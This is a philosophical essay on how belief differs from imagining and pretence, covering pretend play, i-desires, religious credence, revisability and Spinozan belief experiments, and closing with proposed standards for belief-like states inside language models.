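To find out what the lawyer believes, the observer would have to watch her elsewhere. She might, for example, refuse to let her client manage her savings. Her response to evidence could also show the difference, because a damaging bank record might remove any private doubt she had about his guilt without changing the side she argues for.

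People can imagine, suppose or accept that a cup is full because someone offers them ten dollars, but they can't come to believe it for that reason while looking at an empty cup. A player can also drop a premise when the game ends, a reasoner when the proof is complete, and a lawyer when the jury returns its verdict, even if they have learned nothing new about whether the premise is true. Belief isn't tied to a task in this way, though people may forget what they believe or change their minds.

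## Does only belief guide action?

A lawyer who defends a client she thinks guilty acts on a claim she does not believe, so actions are an imperfect guide to belief. They might still show whether someone believes a claim or only imagines it. On the simplest view, beliefs move people to act and imaginings do not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone will pour water on himself if he believes that his pants are on fire, but not if he only imagines the fire.

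Van Leeuwen (2009) gives a longer example in *The Motivational Role of Belief*. Josh learns from a letter that his uncle has died and left him one of two houses. One has an ocean view and a large backyard, and the other is a small inland house in an area full of rats. Whichever house he inherits, he daydreams about life in the other. He looks for deals on grills and surfboards if he inherits the beach house, and for an exterminator if he inherits the inland one. In both cases he thinks about both houses, but he acts on his belief about which one he inherited.

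### Drinking from an empty cup

Pretend play seems to show that belief is not the only state that guides action. A child at a tea party lifts an empty cup to her lips and sighs with pleasure. She believes the cup is empty, and that belief alone would give her no reason to drink from it.

Velleman collected several cases in which imagination seems to guide action. A child who imagines that she is an elephant uses her arm as a trunk to "drink" from a chair, which serves as her pail. Someone having an imaginary conversation mutters her side of it aloud. A man in a metal cage hung high above the ground knows that it will hold him, but he imagines falling and clings to the bars. Velleman concludes that imagining disposes people to act in the same way as believing does, so what distinguishes belief must be how the mind regulates it for truth.

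Nichols and Stich avoid this conclusion by denying that the child's imagining moves her hand directly. "This cup contains tea" is in her possible worlds box, the workspace for pretended contents, and this leads her to believe that if the cup contained tea, she would lift it and drink. She also has a real desire to behave roughly as she would in that case. The belief and the desire together make her tip the cup, much as knowing how a friend walks and wanting to imitate him would make her copy his walk.

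On this account, a pretender only wants to behave in a way similar to the character, which explains why pretenders don't carry out the real action. One student whom Nichols and Stich observed was pretending that there was a burglar in the basement, and she touched the numbers 9-1-1 on a telephone without pressing them. The account also covers characters that have no desires, such as trains and dead cats. Students had no trouble pretending to be these, so their motive can't have been a desire taken from the character.

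### Pterodactyls, surgeons and dinosaurs

Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, points out that, oddly, this account implies the child would play exactly as before if she lost her imaginings but kept her conditional beliefs. Langland-Hassan accepts this and explains pretence without a separate attitude of imagining. Van Leeuwen concludes instead that Nichols and Stich are wrong to give beliefs this role in guiding pretence, and he offers three objections.

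The first concerns outlandish games. He once saw two actors improvise a duel in which they mounted imaginary pterodactyls and began to joust. Nichols and Stich's account seems to require each actor to believe that he would mount a pterodactyl if he were in a duel, which nobody believes. Similarly, a student with a bad grade can pretend to shoot her professor without believing that she would ever do so.

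Nichols and Stich could answer that the strange event belongs in the "if" part of the belief, so the student only has to believe that if she were shooting her professor, she would point a gun at him. This seems right, but it gives imagining a larger role, because what she imagines determines what she pretends to do, while her conditional belief only determines how she acts it out.

The second objection is that people choose what to pretend. Someone playing a doctor can perform an operation or refuse to. If she performs it, Van Leeuwen argues, Nichols and Stich must say she believed she would perform it if she were a doctor. But she chose what to do in the game, and people cannot choose their beliefs. This objection is weaker, because Nichols and Stich allow the conditional to be about what "might" happen as well as what would. She can believe that a doctor might do either, and then choose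 one.

Van Leeuwen's third objection is about pretending to pretend. In the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, James Dean plays Jim, a high school student who explores a deserted mansion with his girlfriend and pretends they are a married couple looking for a house. Van Leeuwen also imagines an adult who pretends to be a child pretending to be a dinosaur. The adult would have to believe that if he were a child, then if he were a dinosaur, he would hunt. Van Leeuwen can make no sense of this belief.

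It makes sense to say instead that if he were a child, he would pretend to be a hunting dinosaur. Van Leeuwen thinks Nichols and Stich cannot say this, because they explain pretence without using the concept of pretending. But they deny only that young children need the concept, and accept that adults have it. The objection would be serious if two-year-olds played games within games, but Van Leeuwen's examples all involve adults.

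### Imagined beliefs and imagined desires

Velleman complains that explanations like Nichols and Stich's make the child "depressingly unchildlike", because she seems to stand outside the game, working out how a tea drinker would behave. Velleman, Currie and Ravenscroft, and Doggett and Egan suggest that in pretence, imaginings guide action as beliefs normally do. The child acts as she does because she imagines that the cup contains tea. In some versions of this view, she also has an imagined desire for tea, which takes the place of thirst.

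Doggett and Egan call an imagined desire an "i-desire". Kind (2016) explains in *Desire-Like Imagination* that an i-desire is neither a real desire nor the thought that one has a desire. A child who is not thirsty can i-desire tea without imagining anything about her own wants. Currie and Ravenscroft came to the idea by thinking about how people predict one another. To guess where an opponent will build in a board game, a player may have to try out the opponent's desires as well as his beliefs. Instead of i-desires, Velleman uses wishes, which are real attitudes toward things the person knows she cannot get.

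On the usual account, people tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. Doggett and Egan propose a parallel rule for imagination, on which people who imagine something tend to act in ways that would make what they i-desire true in the game. The child i-desires to drink tea, so she tips an empty cup, which makes it true in the game that she drinks some.

Doggett and Egan also argue that a pretender need not know how the thing she is pretending to be would behave. Someone can play one of the undead by walking stiffly with her arms out, without having any beliefs about how the undead walk. Kind (2011), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire*, replies that this person is following the conventions for playing the undead, so an ordinary belief and desire still explain what she does. A child in another game may just want to copy an older brother, and Kind sees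 no reason to expect one explanation to fit every game.

She also answers the complaint that this kind of explanation makes children seem unchildlike. The beliefs and desires need not be conscious, so a child can act on them while absorbed in the game. Any such explanation sounds artificial when spelled out, even if it is correct. A lover's behaviour, for example, seems unromantic when explained by a list of beliefs and desires.

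Van Leeuwen objects that replacing beliefs with imaginings divides behaviour too sharply into serious action and pretence. In one example, Jennifer and Leroy are watching people jump into a swimming pool, and after a graceful dive they shout "Ten!" and hold up ten fingers. They are doing more than saying they liked the dive, but they are not quite pretending to be judges. If beliefs and desires produce serious action, and imagined beliefs and desires produce pretence, it is unclear which pair produces this behaviour. A defender could call it serious action done playfully, but Van Leeuwen thinks imagination is needed to explain what makes it playful.

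He argues that pretending to pretend is a problem for this account too. If Dean's imagined beliefs and desires are those of Jim the student, they do not explain why he talks like a married man. If they are those of the married man, Dean has stopped playing Jim.

Van Leeuwen's last objection concerns feelings. Suppose the child pretends that her cup contains a disgusting medicine, drinks it and shudders. Doggett and Egan use i-desires to explain both pretend actions and feelings about imagined events, so they must say that she i-desires to drink the medicine, which explains the drinking, and i-desires not to drink it, which explains the shudder. Van Leeuwen, whose own example is Limburger cheese, asks why the first i-desire produces the action and the second the feeling, rather than the reverse. A real patient can have conflicting desires too, but she drinks a medicine she hates because she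 wants to get well more than she wants to avoid the taste. Doggett and Egan would have to find a similar difference in strength in every such game.

### The audience that stays seated

Kind raises a different problem for i-desires. In the musical *West Side Story*, Chino sets out with a gun to kill Tony. The audience wants Tony to be safe and feels distressed, but stays seated. Supporters of i-desires explain this by saying that the audience only i-desires Tony's safety, and that i-desires do not lead to action the way real desires do. At the tea party, however, an i-desire is supposed to make the child lift her cup. Supporters must therefore say that i-desires lead to action in play but not in responses to fiction. Kind wrote in 2016 that nobody had adequately dealt with this tension.

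One option is to give up one of the explanations. Currie wrote in 1997 that imagined desires do not influence behaviour, which fits the theatre case but does not explain the tea party.

Doggett and Egan's rule suggests a better reply. The child can make it true in the game that she drinks tea, but nobody in the audience can make it true in the story that Tony is safe. Someone who ran on stage and grabbed the gun would only stop the show. When a play does give the audience something to do, they often do it, as when people clap to save the fairy Tinker Bell in *Peter Pan*. So i-desires might always be connected to action but have no effect when no suitable move is available.

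This removes the contradiction but weakens the case for i-desires, because an ordinary desire would have no effect in the theatre for the same reason. As Kind points out, someone driving to the airport can want her friend's plane to have left on time even though she can do nothing about it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers adds that real desires normally lead to action only together with real beliefs, and the audience does not believe that anyone is about to shoot Tony. Kind can also explain why she might clap at *Peter Pan* when sitting beside her four-year-old son, since she does not want to spoil the play for him.

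Kind gives another reason to appeal to ordinary desires rather than imagined ones. People can usually tell whether they believe something or only imagine it, but when they watch a play, they think they simply want things. The philosopher Luke Roelofs replied in 2023 that people are often in a state between a desire and its imagined counterpart, which makes the counterpart hard to notice.

Kind's other reason is that adults hold children responsible for what they want in a game. If her son pretends to be a terrible monster and really bites her, she has to explain that he should not want to be quite so much like a monster. Kind thinks this makes sense only if he has a real desire. This is not her best argument, because she could blame him for the bite whatever mental state caused it.

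Liao and Doggett see a tension in Kind's position, because if belief has an imagined counterpart, it seems arbitrary to deny that desire has one. The philosophers Kyle Blumberg and Margot Strohminger have since used similar reasoning to argue against i-desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued in 2025 that anyone who accepts i-desires because of fiction should also accept imagined hopes, wishes and regrets. They think such states would conflict with the standard view that desire-like imaginings interact with other imaginings but not with real beliefs.

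An ordinary desire to play seems enough to explain why the child lifts her cup. But this does not show that the simple test works, because that desire might combine with her imagining that the cup contains tea, without a conditional belief linking them.

### Picturing tea in a real cup

Van Leeuwen's own theory gives imagining this direct role but relies on mental imagery. Just as someone can look at an empty chair and picture Santa Claus sitting in it, the child sees a real cup and pictures tea inside it. Her brain then plans a movement that suits both the cup and the imagined tea, using what Van Leeuwen calls a forward model, which predicts how her body will move in response to her brain's commands. If she pictures the cup as full to the brim, she may lift it carefully, and as she pictures the tea going down, she may tilt it further.

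Beliefs still matter in this theory. The child pictures tea because she believes that people drink tea from cups, and she keeps track of the fact that the tea is imaginary. Her beliefs help to cause and control the image, but the image is what guides her hand.

Van Leeuwen illustrates the theory with a skunk he met while jogging. He pictured how far it could spray, pictured a route across the street beyond that distance, and ran along it. If he had only pretended there was a skunk, he could have run the same way, but he would have believed the skunk was imaginary and would not have expected to trip over it if he ran into it.

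People can also copy what they imagine. A charades player pictures a bird flapping its wings and flaps her arms. At the pool, an image of a diving judge may come into Jennifer's mind and affect how she gives her opinion, even if she doesn't intend to pretend to be one. Copying an image in this way explains behaviour that is only partly pretence. To explain Dean's performance, Van Leeuwen also appeals to beliefs and imaginings about which story each action belongs to.

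Some of the evidence for this theory comes from studies of movement. Researchers who assume that the brain uses forward models can accurately predict how people will misjudge an arm movement when something helps or resists it. Van Leeuwen admits that nobody had rigorously tested his central claim, that images combine with perception during pretence. It is hard to test because people can't easily act out a pretend scene, such as a tea party, in a brain scanner.

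*Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to his paper, argues that his theory can supplement its rivals but not replace them, because his emphasis on imagery obscures the role of thoughts in more complex pretence, such as Shakespeare's plays. This criticism seems fair even for the tea party. An image of tea may explain how far the child tilts her cup, but not why she drinks the tea instead of pouring it out.

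People who say that only belief guides action can also accept the skunk case, because their claim is about treating something as fictional, not about having mental images. Van Leeuwen believed there was a skunk and that it could spray him, and the image helped him act on those beliefs. The tea party is a better counterexample, since the child both pictures the tea and treats it as fictional.

The dispute is still open. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that imaginings get their power to motivate in the same way beliefs do. It proposes that acting with others, as in a game, strengthens a person's sense of endorsing an imagined way of acting until it can motivate her directly.

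### Who decides when the game stops?

Even if belief and imagination can both guide action directly, they may guide it differently. When Van Leeuwen was in third grade, he and his friend Chris were fighting imaginary monsters in a muddy field, with sticks for swords. Chris called out that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," Chris said. Van Leeuwen ignored the monsters and helped him pull his boot out of the mud, and they went back to their game.

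Van Leeuwen argues that belief guided him in three ways that imagining could not. First, his beliefs affected what he did even during the game. He suggested magic partly because he believed the mud was real and did not want to walk through it. Second, he swung his stick at monsters only while he believed he was playing. He would not have swung it at a monster he imagined in church. Third, beliefs led him to stop playing and to start again. If he had only imagined Chris was free, he would not have gone back to the game.

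Van Leeuwen calls belief the "practical ground" of imagining. This extends Bratman's account of acceptance, in which people take a claim for granted only for a particular task. Van Leeuwen adds that people need beliefs about which task they are doing.

He supports this with a regress argument. The boys' imaginings guide what they do only in a game, so something in their minds must register that they are in one. If that were another imagining, it too would guide them only in certain settings, and something else would have to register those settings. The series has to end with a state that can guide people in any setting, and beliefs can do this. The argument assumes that a player must represent that she is playing. A critic could reply that a parent's funny voice might start a toddler's game without the toddler forming any belief about games.

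This account lets Van Leeuwen accept Velleman's examples but reject his conclusion. Like beliefs, imaginings sometimes cause actions that would satisfy a desire if their content were true. It does not follow that the two have the same effects on action overall, and the example of Josh's two houses shows that they do not. Josh might pretend to phone an exterminator after inheriting the beach house, but only if he believed he was playing.

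The man in the cage is harder to explain, because he is not playing a game. Van Leeuwen suggests the man clings to the bars by reflex, because the sight of the ground far below frightens him. Van Leeuwen also interviewed a woman with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who had felt compelled to say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from car accidents and other disasters, though she said she knew the disasters would not happen. He thinks her obsessive thoughts had taken on some, but not all, of the role of beliefs, and he limits his claim to mentally healthy people.

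*Is Self-Deception Pretense?* examines Gendler's proposal that self-deception is a kind of pretence. It concludes that pretence cannot explain the voluntary actions that result from self-deception. For example, a man who has persuaded himself that his business is safe may refuse to sell it, and he does not think he is playing a game.

### The plastic biscuit

Suppose there is also a plastic biscuit at the tea party. The child holds it to her mouth and makes chewing noises, but she doesn't swallow it. Similarly, Nichols and Stich note that children rarely eat mud pies, even when they are hungry. They use this to argue against the idea of imagined desires. If an imagined belief that the mud is a pie and an imagined desire for pie worked just like the real states, a child would eat the mud.

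Doggett and Egan can answer that the child only has to make it true in the game that she eats the biscuit, and chewing noises are enough. But swallowing the plastic would presumably make it true in the game as well. To explain why she never swallows it, they have to say that she believes the biscuit is plastic and has a real desire not to swallow plastic. Nichols and Stich need the same belief and desire, because without them she might imitate a hungry guest so closely that she swallowed the plastic. On Van Leeuwen's theory, an image of a biscuit may guide how she moves her jaw, but her beliefs stop her from biting. All three accounts therefore need belief to guide her throughout the game, not only when she starts or stops.

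The chewing noises are little evidence of what she believes, because a child who mistook the plastic for food would also chew. Not swallowing it is better evidence that she does not believe it is food, but it is not conclusive, since she might also refuse a real biscuit if she were full. Nor would swallowing the toy prove that she believed it was food, just as Kind's son might really bite someone because he wants to act as much like a monster as he can, without believing that he is one.

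An observer could learn more by giving the child a reason to stop playing. If she is hungry and someone puts a real biscuit next to the plastic one, she may go on offering the plastic one to her toys, but she will eat the real one herself.

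## What keeps imagined contents out of belief, and does evidence mark the line?

A hungry child who offers her toys a plastic biscuit but eats the real one is keeping what she pretends separate from what she believes. Tamar Gendler described this separation, known as quarantining, in 2003. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who imagines winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars in her account.

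Liao and Gendler report that even 15-month-olds show little sign of coming to believe what they pretend. By the age of three, children can explain that a child can see and stroke a real dog but not a pretend one.

Beliefs, by contrast, often enter imagined scenes. In an experiment by Harris and Kavanaugh, a toy bear "poured" milk and the experimenter asked children to dry the floor. They wiped the spot directly below where the bear had poured, although nobody had pointed to it, so they must have used what they believed about falling liquids. Beliefs that clash with the scene usually stay out, as in Nichols and Stich's model.

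The barrier sometimes leaks, which Gendler calls contagion. Someone who has imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate to open the door.

### Three markers of belief

*Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen, 2014) uses this asymmetry to help define "factual belief", the attitude people normally take to mundane truths, such as that dogs have noses. Factual beliefs, like other beliefs, combine with desires to cause actions. Van Leeuwen also defines them by their setting independence, cognitive governance and evidence sensitivity.

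A belief is setting independent if it guides behaviour in every setting where its content is relevant. Suppose a pizza shop offers a discount to customers who know some trivia about Napoleon. A customer who believes that Napoleon was French will say so, and she can use the same belief when she plays Napoleon in a game. If she is only imagining that she is Napoleon, she will not tell the shop that she is, even though this would be relevant. The definition covers only relevant settings because no belief affects everything a person does. For example, her beliefs about Napoleon normally do not affect which pizza she orders.

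Cognitive governance is the one-way influence by which beliefs supply the background for imaginings. Van Leeuwen asks readers to imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat. Most people go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe the statue is marble and marble sinks. But nobody combines those two beliefs with the imagined fall and comes to believe that *David* is at the bottom of the sea. If imaginings supplied the background for beliefs just as freely, people would lose track of what is real whenever they read a novel.

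Hypotheses seem to work similarly. If a chemist believes that acetylene is flammable and hypothesises that a reaction produces it, she will also hypothesise that the reaction produces something flammable. She will not believe this until she has confirmed the hypothesis. Van Leeuwen knew of no experiments on hypotheses, but there are some on stories. Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein found that readers generally assume mathematical, scientific and everyday facts are true in a story even if it does not mention them, though they carry over fewer facts when the story is further from reality.

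Van Leeuwen calls evidence sensitivity "evidential vulnerability". A state is evidentially vulnerable if contrary evidence tends to extinguish it, whether or not the person wants this. For example, a woman believes that her bike is in the garage and that her friend Bryan is not using it. If she looks inside and the bike is gone, the first belief disappears because it conflicts with what she sees. The second may go too, even though she has not seen Bryan, because it no longer fits with her other beliefs. But a child pretending that a horse lives in the garage can look inside, see no horse and carry on with the game.

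If evidence is to distinguish belief from imagination, the change it produces in a belief must be involuntary, because people sometimes revise what they imagine in response to evidence too. A novelist who has imagined a café on a real street may remove it when she learns that there isn't one there, but she can also keep it.

Van Leeuwen thinks these features occur together for a good reason. A ditch is as dangerous to someone playing a game as to anyone else, so a state that tracks ditches should respond to evidence and stay active in every setting. But the features don't always occur together. People's intuitive expectations about how objects move guide them in every setting and shape what they imagine, yet education does little to change these expectations. Van Leeuwen calls them close cousins of factual beliefs.

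### Is religious belief ordinary belief?

Van Leeuwen's most disputed claim is that many religious attitudes, which he calls "religious credence", generally lack all three features. People hold these attitudes sincerely and as part of their identity, but he thinks that in these three respects the attitudes are closer to imagining than to factual belief. People can hold the same claim with either attitude. A student who misread a history book may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may hold that claim as a credence.

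Van Leeuwen's evidence about settings includes a study of the Vezo people of Madagascar by the anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris. They told some people a story about a death that involved ritual, and described a corpse to others in plain physical terms. Those who heard the ritual story were more likely to say that the dead person could still think and feel. In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen adds a study of Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, who chose how much to give to charity. All of those who answered while the call to prayer was audible picked the most generous option, compared with fewer than half of those who answered in the following 20 minutes.

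On governance, Van Leeuwen cites an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. The participants belonged to religions that, as Van Leeuwen describes them, teach that God or a divine being is all-powerful and present everywhere. They read stories in which God helped several people, with no order given. When they recalled the stories, they tended to describe God as helping one person and then another. According to their doctrine, God could have helped everyone at once, so the doctrine had not supplied the background for what they recalled.

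People who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 dropped that belief when almost nothing happened, but members of doomsday groups often become more committed when the predicted day passes. Van Leeuwen also cites Romy Sauvayre's research on people who left cults. In 71 per cent of cases, a conflict of values triggered their final doubts, for example when they decided that the leader had behaved immorally. Van Leeuwen takes this to show that evidence had not sustained their convictions.

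But someone who believes a doctrine because she trusts the leader has some reason to doubt it when she stops trusting him. Van Leeuwen himself describes an experiment in which children heard some toy animals name familiar objects correctly and others name them incorrectly. The children later relied more on the accurate animals when learning new names. He counts this as evidence sensitivity, and the cult member may be doing something similar, although immoral conduct is weaker evidence of unreliability than misnaming a familiar object.

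The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the distinction between credence and factual belief. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017), he argues that some beliefs about ordinary matters of fact also depend on context, while some beliefs about the supernatural guide people in many contexts. He explains the variation by how intuitive a claim seems at the time, which depends partly on how easily the mind processes it (its fluency). In a shorter reply to Van Leeuwen, Levy (2017) points out that people who have studied evolution at college often draw conclusions that conflict with it, because they accept the theory but find it hard to reason with. Creationist ideas come so easily that even scientists show signs of having to suppress them.

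Van Leeuwen answers that popular religious ideas are easy to think with. Nobody struggles to understand the idea that God is watching, and it is no harder to understand 20 minutes after the call to prayer. He adds that Levy's examples are not what he calls factual beliefs. The belief that a task was dull, for instance, is partly a value judgement, while the corresponding factual belief would be that one had completed the task.

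The point about fluency is a good one, but it does not rule out ordinary belief, because people also respond to reminders of things they factually believe. A driver may know there is a speed camera on her route and still slow down only when she passes the warning sign. The shopkeepers may have believed all day that God was watching and thought about it more while they could hear the call. Van Leeuwen's definition allows for lapses such as forgetting, which makes it hard to tell an inactive credence from a belief that someone has temporarily forgotten.

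His appeal to the definition of "factual belief" is less persuasive. If any state that fails the three tests is by definition not a factual belief, no example of a setting-dependent factual belief could count against him. Evidence that the three features do not usually occur together, or that religious attitudes do not usually lack them, still could. In *Religious credence is not factual belief*, the philosopher Talmont-Kaminski (2016) offers rain dances as a possible counterexample. A dance is supposed to bring rain, so a drought could be evidence that it doesn't work, and people use their beliefs about how to perform the ritual to work out whether it will succeed.

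*There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) argues that when people don't act as we expect believers to, the reason in many cases, though far from all, is the content of their belief rather than a different attitude. For instance, someone who believes that God readily forgives small sins has less reason to avoid them than someone who expects to be punished for each one.

Van Leeuwen's account fits some religious practices well. *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of Jews who may say at a Passover Seder that God spared their firstborn sons, and elsewhere insist that the story is historically false. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann found that many evangelical Christians play make-believe games to make God feel real. Levy accepts that her subjects were partly playful, but notes that they were at least half aware of this, and that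 they were whiter, richer and better educated than most religious people. So some religious attitudes may be of the kind Van Leeuwen describes, but the evidence does not show how common they are.

### Can a belief be impossible to revise?

Many philosophers hold that people are strongly inclined to revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, and that a state without this tendency is not a belief. But people often keep what seem to be beliefs in spite of the evidence. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, therefore requires only that a person be able to revise her beliefs in response to evidence, even if she is too stubborn to do it.

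1. If someone believes a claim and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, she has a rational obligation to revise her belief.
2. If she has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, she can revise it using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if she believes a claim and has such evidence against it, she can revise her belief.

So a state she cannot revise in this way is not a belief, though it might be a supposition, a pretence or some other attitude.

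One objection is that people cannot have obligations about their beliefs because they do not control them at will. Helton replies that people have obligations about their emotions too. Someone who has needlessly hurt a friend ought to feel remorse, and the friend may reasonably resent her if she only acts sorry, whether or not she can feel remorse at will.

For the second premise, Helton gives the example of a person who cannot read Mandarin. Rationality does not require them to correct a mistaken view of what a text says by looking at a Mandarin translation, but it might require this of someone who reads the language. The obligation is removed only when a person lacks the necessary mechanisms or skills. Suppose someone believes that 8 × 6 = 46 and therefore splits a restaurant bill wrongly. She may be unable to correct her view of the bill while she believes this about multiplication, but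 she still ought to correct it. A belief can therefore pass Helton's test even if another belief prevents the person from revising it.

Delusions are the obvious counterexample, since most people would say that Fred, the man with Capgras delusion, believes that his wife is an impostor. Helton accepts that if he really cannot revise the idea, it is not a belief, even if he sincerely endorses it, acts on it and draws many conclusions from it. But her distinction between mechanisms and other mental states makes it harder to say whether he can revise it. He may still have that ability if only the missing feeling of familiarity stops him from changing his mind, but he lacks it if the illness has damaged the mechanism by which he revises such ideas.

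The test also gives odd results in simpler cases. Imagine a woman who believes that her brother lives in Leeds. A brain injury leaves her unable to revise this one belief but changes nothing else. She still sends his letters to Leeds, takes the train there to visit him and tells anyone who asks that he lives there. On Helton's view, once she has evidence that he has moved and cannot respond to it, she no longer believes that he lives in Leeds. It would be strange to say that she is now supposing or pretending, since she cannot stop at will and she acts on the idea in every setting. Helton could say that she has some other attitude with no ordinary name, but that attitude would do almost everything a belief does.

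The second premise is also open to doubt, because inability does not always cancel an obligation. A debtor who has lost all her money still owes what she borrowed. Helton could reply that rational obligations differ from debts, and the Mandarin example gives that reply some support. A critic could answer that the injured woman ought to revise her belief but cannot, which excuses her without changing what she believes.

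In an earlier version of the argument, *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton explains how a capacity can exist without showing. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it will not break when dropped. Similarly, strong emotion or inattention may prevent people from revising a belief that they could revise in other conditions. A father who has watched footage of his daughter shoplifting may refuse to accept it that evening but admit it a month later. Many stubborn convictions can therefore still count as beliefs. But this also makes the test harder to apply, because an observer who sees no revision cannot easily tell whether the capacity is missing or only hidden.

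Another way to weaken the test is to treat evidence sensitivity as a norm, much as Shah and Velleman treat truth. Fred's belief can then violate the norm and still be a belief. This fits how people talk about delusions, but it does not help an observer tell which state he is in.

Some people who seem to ignore evidence may be responding to it. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, argues that a belief that looks bizarre to an outsider may be reasonable given someone's other beliefs and the authorities she trusts. If she trusts her preacher far more than any geologist, a geologist's report may hardly change her view of the age of the earth. To test whether she responds to evidence, a researcher would have to use evidence that she considers strong.

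Responding to evidence doesn't show that a state is a belief, either. Children can agree that every red block is a cookie and then pretend that there are cookies in a tin. If they open the tin and find no red blocks, they will probably stop pretending it contains any. Because they can always change the rule, this revision is voluntary in a way that the woman's change of mind about her bike is not. An observer who sees only the revision could miss this difference.

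### Do people believe whatever they understand?

Helton's test concerns how people revise beliefs, not how they form them. She limits it this way because if beliefs had to be formed on good evidence, and people by default believed everything they thought about, it could turn out that nobody has any beliefs.

Spinoza held that understanding a claim already includes accepting it. On this Spinozan view, people believe everything they think about. Descartes is associated with the contrasting view that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived the Spinozan view in the 1990s, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has defended a version of it. If they are right, nobody can merely entertain a claim. Someone who supposes that a cup is full must believe it at first, if only for a moment, and then make an effort to reject it.

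If rejection is a separate step that takes effort, as the view holds, interrupting people should leave them believing false claims but should not make them reject true ones. In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this by telling participants that they would learn words from the Hopi language. They read statements such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials, a tone then sounded and they had to press a button.

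Later, the participants judged whether each statement was true or false. They were right about true statements 55 per cent of the time without an interruption and 58 per cent with one. Interruption reduced correct answers for false statements from 55 to 35 per cent and raised the share that participants called true from 21 to 33 per cent.

In 1993, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone tested whether such mistakes affect decisions. Participants read reports of two crimes in which false statements appeared in red. Some participants read false statements that made a crime sound worse, and others read ones that made it sound less serious. Half of the participants also had to watch for a particular digit while they read. All participants then recommended prison sentences, and the table gives the averages in years.

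| Reading condition | False statements made the crime sound worse | False statements made the crime sound less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted | 7.03 | 6.03 |
| Interrupted | 11.15 | 5.83 |

Interrupted readers gave much longer prison sentences when the red statements made the crime sound worse, although they knew that red meant false. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that these readers had believed the statements and had no chance to reject them.

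Another possible explanation for the Hopi result is that participants remembered a statement, forgot whether it was true and guessed that it was. Learning that a monishna is not a star told them almost nothing about what it is, so they had little to remember except the statement and its "false" label.

In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov tested whether understanding a claim always means believing it, using statements that differed in how much people learn from finding out they are false. For example, people learn more about a man from hearing that he does not own a television than from hearing that he does not walk barefoot to work. Interruption made participants worse at remembering that a statement was false only when its being false was uninformative. If understanding a claim always meant believing it, interruption should have had the same effect on both kinds of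 statement.

In their second experiment, participants read statements labelled true, labelled false or left unlabelled, then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They were faster to recognise a word that the statement implied when the statement was labelled true than when it was labelled false or had no label. The participants seem to have understood the unlabelled statements without accepting them. On the Spinozan view, they should have treated those statements as true until they had a reason to reject them.

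Later studies found further limits. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) reported that readers who already had firm beliefs about a subject, such as that soap is not edible, could reject false statements about it even while distracted. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2013) gave people trivia from sources that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who knew each source's reliability in advance remembered truth and falsehood equally well, even after a week. This counts against the idea that the mind marks only false claims and treats unmarked ones as true.

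The findings about crime reports are harder to explain as guesses about forgotten labels, since the false statements affected a decision in which people were not asked about them. The findings may show that distracted people often accept what they read. The claim that nobody can understand a statement without believing it is stronger, and Hasson's results count directly against it.

A child at a pretend tea party can see that her cup is empty, and she already knows a good deal about cups. Distracted readers rejected false statements under these conditions, which counts against the view that she believes for an instant that the cup is full. Even if she does, a belief that disappears before she acts on it or draws any conclusion about the real table has almost none of the effects that distinguish believing from pretending.

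## What would count as a belief in a neural network?

A hungry child at a tea party shows what she believes by eating the real biscuit. A language model does not get hungry, so researchers need other evidence. Economists often find out what people believe by offering them bets, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Unlike with a child, however, researchers can read every activation in a network, change a few of them and run the same text again.

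Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for beliefs, meaning internal states that mark a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that help determine what the model writes. Some critics think this is hopeless because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the critics confuse the goal of training with the way a model achieves it. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people ended up tracking the truth about many things. Models might track the truth too, because doing so helps them predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein accept, however, that models may turn out to have no such internal states.

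### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The table pairs each standard with the human test it most resembles and shows how a child's pretence could meet that standard.

| Standard | What it requires | Closest human test | How a pretence could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually marks true claims as true, on questions the model should get right | Regulation for truth, including evidence sensitivity | A child pretends that an overturned cup is empty, and it really is |
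| Coherence | The markings fit together logically and survive rewording | Use in inference | If the blue cup is full in the game, it is not empty in the game |
| Uniformity | The same kind of marking works for every subject | Setting independence | She pretends things about cups, guests and the weather in the same way |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Guidance of action | She tips the cup because it "contains" tea |

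Accuracy only loosely resembles evidence sensitivity, since markings can be right without changing when the evidence does. Uniformity and setting independence are also only loosely alike, because the first is about different subjects, such as cities and numbers, and the second is about different situations, such as playing a game and leaving it.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat the accuracy requirement as a starting point, although people have plenty of false beliefs. Someone learning to interpret an unknown language would start with sentences about rain, not monetary policy, because she can assume that the speakers are right about whether it is raining. Similarly, once researchers have a method that works on settled facts, they can use it to look for a model's mistakes.

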